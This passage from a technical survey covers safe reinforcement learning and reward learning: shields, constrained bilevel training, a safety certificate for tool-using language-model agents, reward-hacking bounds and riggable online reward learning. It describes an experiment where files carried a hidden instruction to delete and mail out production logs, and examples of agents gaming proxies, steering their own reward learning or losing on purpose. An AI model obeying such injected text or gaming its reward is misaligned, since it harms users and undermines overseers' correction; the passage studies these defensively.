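No bracket can be negative, and each is zero if the planner takes the best action there. If the limits leave those actions available and the values are finite, the planner's first action has the lowest true cost, even though the planner predicts the wrong states. Nobody knows Q\* in advance, so the learner has to approximate this cost from experience.

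A learned cost can't fix the constraints in the same way, because the constraints apply to the states the model predicts. A car whose model ignores ice plans to stay in its lane but slides out of it on an icy road.

The planner must also always have a safe plan available. A vehicle that plans only a short way ahead may get near the wall too fast to avoid hitting it. The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a state where the vehicle can safely remain, such as at a standstill. At the next step, the vehicle can then safely follow the rest of the old plan and stay stopped, whatever reward the agent has adopted. This argument also requires an accurate model, and robust versions replace the single prediction with a set of possible outcomes that must include the real one.

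Gros and Zanon's formulation also lets the planner exceed a limit on the state for a penalty, so that the optimiser always has a solution. A learned cost can outweigh this penalty. If the penalty is 100 and a shortcut that exceeds the limit reduces the learned cost by 150, the planner takes the shortcut. Safety is independent of the learned cost only if the planner is never allowed to exceed the limits.

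### Learning a reward under a constraint

When the learner is constrained, an upper level can't rely on the gradient methods described earlier, because the best feasible policy may not change smoothly with the reward. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* offers a method for this case. The upper level sets v = (x, y), where x determines the reward and y the constraint. The lower level looks for policy parameters θ that

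maximise J_r(θ, x) subject to J_c(θ, y) ≥ 0,

where J_r and J_c are the expected discounted totals of reward and constraint signal. The upper level minimises a loss G(v, θ), averaged over the policies that actual training runs return.

In the paper's reward-design example, y is fixed. The agent's reward is the task reward plus an adjustable bonus, and the upper loss is a penalty for large x minus the task reward the trained policy earns. As with shaping, a bonus can help a training run of limited length even if it leaves the best feasible policy unchanged.

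To find out how v affects training, the method replaces every reward and constraint signal with a weighted coin flip that has the same average. If rewards lie between −10 and 10, a reward of 4 becomes +20 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Raising the reward to 5 only changes the probability of +20 to 0.625. The program can therefore calculate how much more or less likely a training run would have been under slightly different rewards, and it moves v towards values that make good runs more likely. This avoids differentiating through the learner, but every coin flip adds noise.

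The theorem assumes that the signals are bounded and vary smoothly with v, and that for every v some policy meets the constraint with a fixed amount to spare. It also needs a finite set of actions, a simulator that can return to earlier states, and a policy class in which every action always has a nonzero probability and no direction of change in the parameters is redundant. Three bounds then hold on average:

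- The squared gradient of the upper loss is at most ε_o.
- The policy's reward falls short of the best feasible reward by at most a constant times ε_ℓ.
- The constraint violation is at most another constant times ε_ℓ.

Here ε_ℓ is the larger of the chosen accuracy δ and an error that depends on the policy class and doesn't shrink with more training. The number of environment steps grows roughly as δ⁻⁶ε_o⁻², so reducing both δ and ε_o tenfold takes about 100 million times as many steps. In the unconstrained theorem of Saxena and colleagues, a tenfold smaller error takes 100 times as many. The proof doesn't show that the δ⁻⁶ε_o⁻² growth is unavoidable.

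The bound on violations is an average over training runs as well as episodes, so an individual run can still return a policy that exceeds the limit. If half the runs return a policy that stays 0.5 below the limit and the other half return one that exceeds it by 0.5, the average violation is zero. The theorem also places no limit on violations during training. Since every action keeps a nonzero probability, an agent that keeps running in states where a catastrophic action is available may eventually take it, unless a filter blocks it.

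### One certificate for every controller

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, designed a shield for software agents built on language models. These agents act through tool calls, such as deleting a file, and no equation of motion describes the results. The shield relies on logs instead:

1. An engineer describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory, and marks some situations as unsafe.
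2. For each situation and action, the engineer lists the possible next situations. The program estimates their probabilities from the logs, with a margin of error.
3. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest risk that any agent could cause.
4. If this risk is over budget, the program forbids one more action in one situation and repeats step 3.

The calculation in step 3 is

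V̄_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over probabilities q within the margin for a, of Σ q(s′)V̄_{k−1}(s′),

where k is the number of steps left. V̄ is 1 in an unsafe situation and 0 once the agent has handed control to a person. The maximum over actions makes the reward irrelevant, because the program assumes that the agent always takes the most dangerous permitted action. With confidence 1 − δ in the logs, no agent that keeps to the permitted actions has a higher chance than V̄_T(s₀) of reaching an unsafe situation within T steps. An operator can therefore retrain the agent, or replace it, without recalculating the certificate.

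The margins can greatly increase the estimated risk. For an action with two possible outcomes, in a system with 100 situation-action pairs, 4,000 records of that action give a margin of 3.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the action caused harm in 1% of the records, the program assumes 4.2%, and ten uses in one task carry a 35% risk of harm. If the logs contain too few records of an action, the program assumes the worst outcome on the engineer's list.

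Baheri and Wei first tested the shield on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. The certificate for one shield was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. The true risk never exceeded the certificate in 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes. Because of this caution, the shield forbade half of the available actions, whereas it would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used every record.

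Baheri and Wei built a shield for a simulated file system from the logs of a scripted agent that had never done anything harmful. A simpler shield, which treated the frequencies in those logs as the true probabilities, assigned harm a probability of zero and blocked nothing. Under that shield, an adversarial agent caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's shield blocked 4.2% of actions and stopped the adversary every time.

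They then put small language models behind the same shield. In about a quarter of the episodes, the first file the model read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. These are the results for 150 episodes each, with the models always choosing their likeliest reply:

| Agent | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Task done without shield | Task done with shield |
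|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The middle-sized model tended to change file permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked this and prompted the model again, it went back for the confirmation, which is why it completed more tasks.

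The certificate assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that matters about the past. If the outcome probabilities also depend on the rest of the history, by up to η in total, the certified risk rises by up to Tη/2. For a ten-step task with a risk budget of 5%, η can't exceed 0.01 even if the risk is otherwise zero. The largest difference Baheri and Wei measured in the file-system logs was 0.08, and chance alone could have produced 0.20. The logs are therefore consistent with the assumption, but far too coarse to confirm it at the accuracy the certificate needs. Baheri and Wei say their test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but can never certify that it is adequate.

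### Harms that a filter misses

Someone has to name the unsafe states in advance. The file-system shield guards against particular ways of altering, deleting and sending files. If the agent mails out a confidential document that no one thought to list, the harm happens even though the certificate remains valid. The problem is probably worse with more capable agents, because they can find more ways to cause harm through permitted actions.

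A filter can also be safe because the agent achieves nothing. Baheri and Wei point out that a shield permitting only halting always passes, and they call it "safe and useless". The smallest model they tested came close to this, since it always began with a forbidden call and never finished the task. The certificate also assumes that the agent can stop at any time without harm, which is reasonable for an agent working in a file system but not for one flying an aircraft.

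Other harms depend on more than a single state. If the delivery robot serves the same street last every day, each trip is harmless but the pattern is unfair. An engineer can encode some patterns in the state by adding memory, as the file-system shield does by recording whether the agent has already made a destructive call. But a robot that drives out of radio range to avoid complaints may pass only through permitted places. To tell this from an ordinary delivery, a filter would need to represent how the trip affects the feedback the robot receives.

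### When the constraint is learned too

The designer may know the safety rule but not which actions will keep the agent within it. Li and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that the agent stays safe after a given action, based on the agent's current belief about which task it faces. If the estimate falls below a threshold, their filter substitutes an action from a second policy trained only for safety. They tested this on a simulated running robot with a speed limit and target speeds of up to twice that limit. Violations stayed near zero over three random seeds. A comparison method that limited expected cost reduced violations, but not to near zero.

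Their equations are exact for an agent with exact beliefs, but the filter in the experiments relies on a network's estimates. Those estimates have no error bound like the one in Baheri and Wei's certificate. The network also learns a discounted form of safety. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a violation at every step will almost surely commit one eventually, yet it still scores 0.91 with a safety discount of 0.99.

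Sometimes the safety rule is partly unknown. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a rule that contains unknown values, such as c in "always keep x below c". A person labels the agent's runs as safe or unsafe. The upper level of the algorithm uses these labels to estimate the unknown values, while the lower level trains a policy under the current rule. In their case studies, the learned limits were close to the true ones, and the policies performed about as well as policies trained with the true limits.

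Even a small error in a learned barrier can make it unsafe. If the wall is at 1 and the learned limit is 1.05, the filter allows speeds up to 1.05 − x, so the vehicle can reach the wall at a speed of 0.05. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the wall is at 1.05. With a learned limit, the guarantee holds only if that limit is no looser than the true one, so we can be no more confident in the guarantee than we are that the limit is tight enough.

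The designer can choose the strictest limit that fits the labels. If the vehicle has gone safely as far as 0.8 and the nearest unsafe run reached 1.1, that limit is c = 0.8. The vehicle is safe as long as the labels are correct and the rule has the right form, but it can't reach a customer at 0.95. To relax the limit, the designer must either get better information about the wall or risk a vehicle by testing past 0.8.

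The upper level's objective in adjusting the constraint also matters. If that objective is the task reward, the upper level has an incentive to loosen the limit, because the best policy under a looser limit earns at least as much. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* describes two applications that avoid this direct conflict by learning y from people's safety judgements or from an expert's behaviour. But behaviour is ambiguous evidence, because an expert who never drives past 0.8 may be avoiding a wall or may have no customers beyond that point.

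## How much error in a learned reward can a guarantee tolerate?

Rewards learned from people are as open to error as learned limits, and a small error can do a lot of damage. Suppose an agent makes one trip a day to one of three places, and its builders have learned a reward from a record of past trips:

| Place | Share of the record | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.95% | 4 | 4 |
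| B | 49.95% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |

The learned reward matches the true reward except at C, where it is 10 too high. Its average error over the record is 0.01, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.95. But the policy that maximizes the learned reward goes to C every day and earns no true reward. The trips in the record earned 5 on average, and the best policy under the true reward would earn 6.

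### Average error and worst-case regret

An agent chooses the wrong policy only if the learned reward is too high for that policy or too low for the best one, and its regret can't exceed the sum of the two errors. If the average error over the data is ε, and every state makes up at least a share p of the data, the regret per step is at most ε/p. Here that is 0.01/0.001 = 10, and the actual regret is 6. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the builders would need an average error below 0.0001. With a million states, p is at most one in a million, so the same guarantee would require an average error below one ten-millionth.

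Fluri and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a low enough error guarantees low regret if the data cover everything the agent could do. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

Regret can jump like this because the best policy may switch abruptly when a reward changes slightly. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study the same jump when an upper level misjudges the reward its lower level already has. Suppose the delivery robot's own reward lacks the rescue penalty, and the firm estimates that the robot values the lawn at 9.5 and the road at 9. A road bonus of 0.51 is enough to change its route, unless the firm has underestimated the gap by 0.02. Wu and colleagues look for a bonus that still works when the estimate is slightly wrong, and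 prove that one exists if the upper level can get its best result without spending its whole budget.

Researchers who know the true reward can measure the error more informatively. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the ordinary distance between two reward functions is a poor guide to whether they rank actions alike. Rewards of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) for two actions are very close but rank the actions oppositely, while (1, 0) and (100, 0) are far apart but rank them identically. *STARC* (2023) introduces distances that first remove differences of scale and shaping, which don't affect the ranking of policies. These distances give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a distance near 0 means the two rewards rank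 policies nearly the same way, a distance near 1 means they rank them nearly oppositely, and almost all pairs are near 0.5. The simplest version gives the two rewards in the table a distance of 0.94, because it ignores how rarely C appears in the record.

### Staying close to known behaviour

Regularisation penalises a policy for departing from a base policy, such as the one that produced the record. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The best policy then visits each place with a probability proportional to its share of the record times exp(learned reward/β):

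| Penalty weight β | Trips to C | Learned reward per trip | True reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 1.5 | 2.2% | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 9.4 | 0.9 |

A moderate penalty helps, but a builder who sees only the learned reward has no sign of where the true reward starts to fall.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a condition under which the true reward can't fall. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the base policy, and σ̃ and σ their standard deviations. For any policy that visits only states and actions the base policy also visits,

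(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in learned reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's. It is about 1 for going to B every day and 999 for going to C every day. The KL divergence separates the two much less sharply, at 0.7 for B and 6.9 for C. The theorem guarantees that B improves on the record by at least 0.72 (the actual gain is 1.0) and that C loses at most 5.1 (the actual loss is 5.0). If the agent maximises the learned reward minus the theorem's penalty, it goes to C on about 1.6% of trips and earns 5.9.

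The correlation r is hard to estimate. If the builders check 500 trips against the true reward, there is a 61% chance that none of those trips went to C. The estimated correlation is then 1, and the recommended penalty is zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalising changes in the choice of actions, as language-model developers do, generally gives no such bound, because small changes in each action can add up to very different states. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step eventually took glucose far outside the healthy range. These are the true rewards there, in thousands:

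| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Learned with no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

The table reports the best penalty weight for each method, which the experimenters could identify only because they had the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the best policy under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the learned one. They solve for that worst reward exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

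(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²), where g = (gain in learned reward)/σ̃.

In the example, this raises the guaranteed gain at B from 0.72 to 0.89. For C the bound equals the actual loss, so correlation alone can't support a better one. Their method also did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case across five test environments, but it too has to assume a value of r.

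A KL penalty can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach any average learned reward, however high, with almost no KL divergence. For example, suppose an error above t has probability 1/t², so that an error above a million has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises that probability to one in 100,000 increases its average learned reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. Since it behaves normally the rest of the time, its true reward hardly changes.

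If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a true reward with no upper limit grows without bound as the penalty weight shrinks. Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that exploited one of the models. If 1% of replies had used the best text they found, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13. But they doubt that errors are independent of the true reward in practice.

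### When can optimising a proxy never hurt?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee, that raising the learned reward never lowers the true one. They call two reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if the functions rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't partly clean a room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.

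Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, it earns 1.5 under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. If it cleans only the attic, it earns 1 under both, so the two functions rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. A policy's return is the sum of the reward for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them, so it is linear in the visit counts. Random policies allow small changes to these counts in every direction the environment permits. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, or one of them is constant, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The only unhackable pairs are therefore equivalent ones, which rank all policies identically,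 and trivial ones, where one function gives every policy the same score.

Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these sets still allow small changes in every direction. But if the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A program that only chooses among a few finished policies could therefore safely use a proxy that would be unsafe for training.

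The restriction can be severe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set containing only the best policy for that reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is useful for deciding whether to replace the reference policy, but it doesn't cover the policies an agent passes through during training.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because a pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the two policies that make it so differ by a tiny amount, or if no training run would find them.

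### Several rewards for the same behaviour

More data can't always remove the error, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. If an expert goes to B every day, any reward that is highest at B fits this behaviour equally well, and so does a reward of zero everywhere. But these rewards can lead to different choices if B closes. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how this can go wrong when people's choices reflect what they expect to happen next. Its example has three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward −1, and a goal with reward M. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the ordinary state reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε. There it can stay or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the ordinary state.

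With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy keeps moving. It spends an average of 15 steps in the ordinary state, one at the stepping stone and one at the goal, so it earns 19 points every 17 steps, or about 1.1 per step. When future rewards are counted, the stepping stone is worth 16.8 points more than the ordinary state, and the goal is worth 18.9 more.

Now suppose that the learned reward is 87% true reward and 13% this value:

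| Policy | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| Stay at the stepping stone | 1.31 | −1 |

The agent stays at the stepping stone forever, which is the worst policy available. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a 0.3% share of value is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share is enough if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Potential-based shaping with the same values would do no harm, because an agent that stays put gets no extra reward from it.

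Standard methods for learning from preferences can produce this mixture. They assume that people compare two short clips by the rewards within them. A person may instead prefer a clip that ends at the stepping stone because of where it leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way and always compare two single moves from the same state, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, even with unlimited data. Longer clips produce a mixture. The theorem about small shares covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect learned rewards in real environments to mix reward and value less neatly. The danger is greatest where the agent can visit the rewarding states only rarely but can stay indefinitely in a state that leads to them.

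### How much would a designer have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers, asks how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The argument has these premises:

1. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
2. The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
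3. Rewards depend only on outcomes. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they have no connection with which outcomes the agent can bring about.

The paper compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random controls falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange the world to suit it, and the result would probably be terrible. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between these two levels. Its first theorem states that to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

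(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is slightly above the average true reward from maximising a random reward function, and KL compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The factor 1/p arises because one good outcome is not enough. If each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable, the designer needs to identify about a thousand.

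With V† = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons. That is a lot of feedback, but only about 290 megabytes of data. The paper's claim that safe specification is impractical depends on much larger numbers. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper suggests that identifying one good outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

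The third premise is the easiest to dispute. If rewards are independent, learning that one broken vase is bad reveals nothing about any other vase. People's preferences are much more regular than that. A second theorem allows rewards to be identical within groups of similar outcomes but still requires them to be independent between groups. The paper argues that this hardly helps if all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. But a broad group such as "nobody gets hurt" probably contains something attainable in almost any environment, which would make the bound small.

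The paper offers two remedies. One is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Its third theorem states that, for any budget of information, there is some proxy and some strength of KL penalty with which the agent does better than it would with no information, unless the best uninformed policies are all equally good in practice. The penalty table above shows the same pattern, with the best result in the middle. The theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength. The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy while the agent acts, which removes the first premise. The paper leaves open when this would work.

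### Planning with every reward that fits

Instead of relying on one learned reward, an agent can keep a probability for each reward that fits the evidence. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to bound the regret of a policy when the only evidence is a set of expert demonstrations:

1. Draw sample rewards from the posterior, the probabilities that remain after taking the demonstrations into account.
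2. For each sample, calculate how much less the policy earns than the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort these losses and read off a high percentile, with an allowance for sampling error.

If the program draws 59 independent samples, there is a 95% chance that the largest loss among them is at or above the 95th percentile of the posterior. Brown and Niekum tested their bound on grid navigation and simulated driving, and reported that it needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of bound to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. The bounds were correct in almost all of its test environments.

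The allowance in step 3 accounts only for the number of samples. The posterior comes from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method by Ramachandran and Amir, which assumes that an expert chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. The method also needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to different rewards before any demonstrations. If the prior assigns the true reward zero probability, or the expert makes systematic mistakes, the true regret can exceed the bound.

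*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) also uses comparisons between demonstrations. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and puts the prior on the weights. The program records how much of each feature a policy collects, so it can score the policy under thousands of sampled rewards with one multiplication each. The δ-quantile of these scores is a lower bound on the policy's return with confidence 1 − δ. But people may compare clips by where they lead, as in Marklund and colleagues' model. If they do, a program that assumes they compare only the rewards shown will assign more probability to the wrong reward as it sees more comparisons.

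A reward written by hand is also evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) interprets it in light of the training environments the designer had in mind, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those environments.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer worked in a town without gravel, so the written reward gives gravel a value of 0. In a new town, a gravel shortcut reaches the customer in one step. The written reward values the shortcut at 10 and the road at 9. The designer's choice of reward contains no information about gravel, so the robot's beliefs about gravel don't change from the prior. If the prior makes gravel equally likely to be worth −5, 0 or 5, the shortcut is worth 5, 10 or 15. A robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut, and one that maximises the worst-case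 reward takes the road. If the prior includes only 0 and 5, both robots take the shortcut, however much damage gravel does.

Taking the worst case also requires a common zero point. Adding 100 to every reward under one hypothesis doesn't change how policies rank under it, but it keeps that hypothesis from ever being the worst. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes one option, which is to measure each reward relative to some reference features. If the road is the reference, the shortcut's relative reward is −4, 1 or 6, depending on the hypothesis, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these values.

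These methods treat demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards as evidence that the agent cannot influence. An agent that keeps learning while it acts may be able to influence that evidence, which can make the reward-learning process riggable.

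## When does learning a reward give the agent a reason to steer what it learns?

An agent that acts while still learning its reward function may be able to reach evidence that favours a function that is easier to maximise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent that learns and acts in one continuous life gains by steering its own learning.

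### Riggable and influenceable processes

In their model the agent takes n actions and receives n observations, and the complete record of both is a history, h. A reward-learning process is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The agent scores each possible life by the reward function R it will have learned by the end of that life. An action can raise this score by bringing about something to which R assigns a high reward, or by making the agent more likely to learn a reward function that assigns higher rewards.

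A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function is a fact about the environment, μ, and the history is only evidence about that fact:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Here P(R | μ) gives the right reward function for each environment, and P(μ | h) is the agent's Bayesian belief about which environment it is in. The process is influenceable if no choice of P(R | μ) makes the equation true for every history.

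Unriggability is a weaker property that concerns only the average reward function. Let e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R be the average of the reward functions the agent considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the agent's life, the expected value of e(h) at the end is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's expected future belief equals its present belief, whichever experiment it runs.

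Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The learning rule is always the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make banking right in this world, and asking the father would make medicine right in the same world, so the answer can't be a fact about the world alone.
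- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

### Paying to learn the easier reward

A riggable learning process can make an agent choose a plan that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows in advance how each parent will answer. Reward function A gives 10 for becoming a banker, and reward function B gives 1 for becoming a doctor. Asking the mother always results in A, but subtracts 1 from the reward under both functions. Asking the father always results in B and subtracts nothing.

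| Plan | Score under A | Score under B | Function learned | Score the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask M, become a banker | 9 | −1 | A | 9 |
| Ask F, become a banker | 10 | 0 | B | 0 |
| Ask M, become a doctor | −1 | 0 | A | −1 |
| Ask F, become a doctor | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |

If the agent becomes a banker, asking F scores one point more than asking M under both A and B. The agent still prefers to ask M, because it will then have learned A and will count 9 points, whereas after asking F it would judge the same career by B and count none. It would give up anything up to 9 points to ask M, although it already knows the answer.

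Armstrong and colleagues say that an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when, under every reward function the learning process could produce, every possible outcome of its chosen plan scores lower than every possible outcome of some other plan. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. For each reward function, we can set a threshold that the better plan always scores above and the worse plan always scores below. Under an unriggable process, both plans lead to the same average reward function and therefore the same average threshold. The better plan's average score is above that threshold and the worse plan's is below it, so the agent doesn't choose the worse plan.

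Their converse is that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each function with another and preserves mixtures of them. If asking M carried no penalty, for example, the process would look harmless, because the child would still ask M but would lose nothing by it. Subtracting 1 from both functions whenever the child asks M is a relabelling, and it produces the table above.

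The guarantee for unriggable processes is narrow, because it excludes only plans that are worse under every candidate reward function. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side a chess program plays. The program is rewarded for a white win if it plays white and for a black win if it plays black. Before the flip, it can swap the two rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

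A theorem shows that for every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, and hence the same best behaviour, provided that we may enlarge the set of possible environments. But the facts that determine the right reward in this second process can be odd. For the parents who flip coins, one solution is that when both would say "banker", the right reward is 1.5 times the banker's function minus half the doctor's, which nobody would choose as a description of the child's interests. The theorem shows that the two properties are close algebraically, but it doesn't stop the chess program from losing on purpose.

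### Asking what the answer would have been

The remedy is to tie the reward to something the agent can't change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what somebody wrote there an hour ago, the agent can only find out what that was. If it refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward function. The agent can't choose its reward function this way if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. It can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained.

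This works for any learning process. Choose a default policy π₀ and define the right reward function in environment μ as the one that π₀ would have led to:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula, so the new process is uninfluenceable. If the default is "ask M", the child in the table knows that A is right, so it becomes a banker without asking, avoids the penalty for asking, and scores 10 points. It becomes a doctor and scores 1 point if the default is "ask F".

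Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, with money one step from the start and a stethoscope one step in the other direction. The money was worth 10 under the banker's function, the stethoscope 1 under the doctor's, and every step cost 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent kept an even mixture of the two functions. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer counted as correct:

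| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary learner's own estimate | Ordinary learner's correct score | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents' answers were known to differ, the ordinary learner walked to the mother to hear an answer it already knew. When both parents would say "doctor", it did not ask, kept its mixture and took the money. When coin flips decided the answers, it asked the father because he was closer. It scored low in that case because the experimenters' choice of default policy made the mother's answer the correct one. If the default had been to ask the father, his answer would have been correct and the ordinary learner would have lost nothing.

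The remedy has other drawbacks. The agent has to predict what would have happened under the default policy, which can take a lot of computation. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, it may also ignore a real correction if nobody would have made that correction under the default policy. Suppose the delivery firm objects to ruts in the lawn only after seeing some. If the default is a robot that never leaves the depot, there would have been no ruts and nobody would have objected to them, so the real robot has no reason to stop making them. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process therefore needs a rigorous specification in advance, down to what "asking" and "parent" mean.

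### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed another way to fix the reward outside the agent's reach in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a machine maximise the same reward function, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior over θ and treats the person's behaviour as evidence:

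P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(data | θ, the machine's actions)

The agent tries to maximise the reward for the true θ, which stays the same whatever the agent does or believes. If the prior and the likelihood are correct, the learning process is uninfluenceable and therefore also unriggable.

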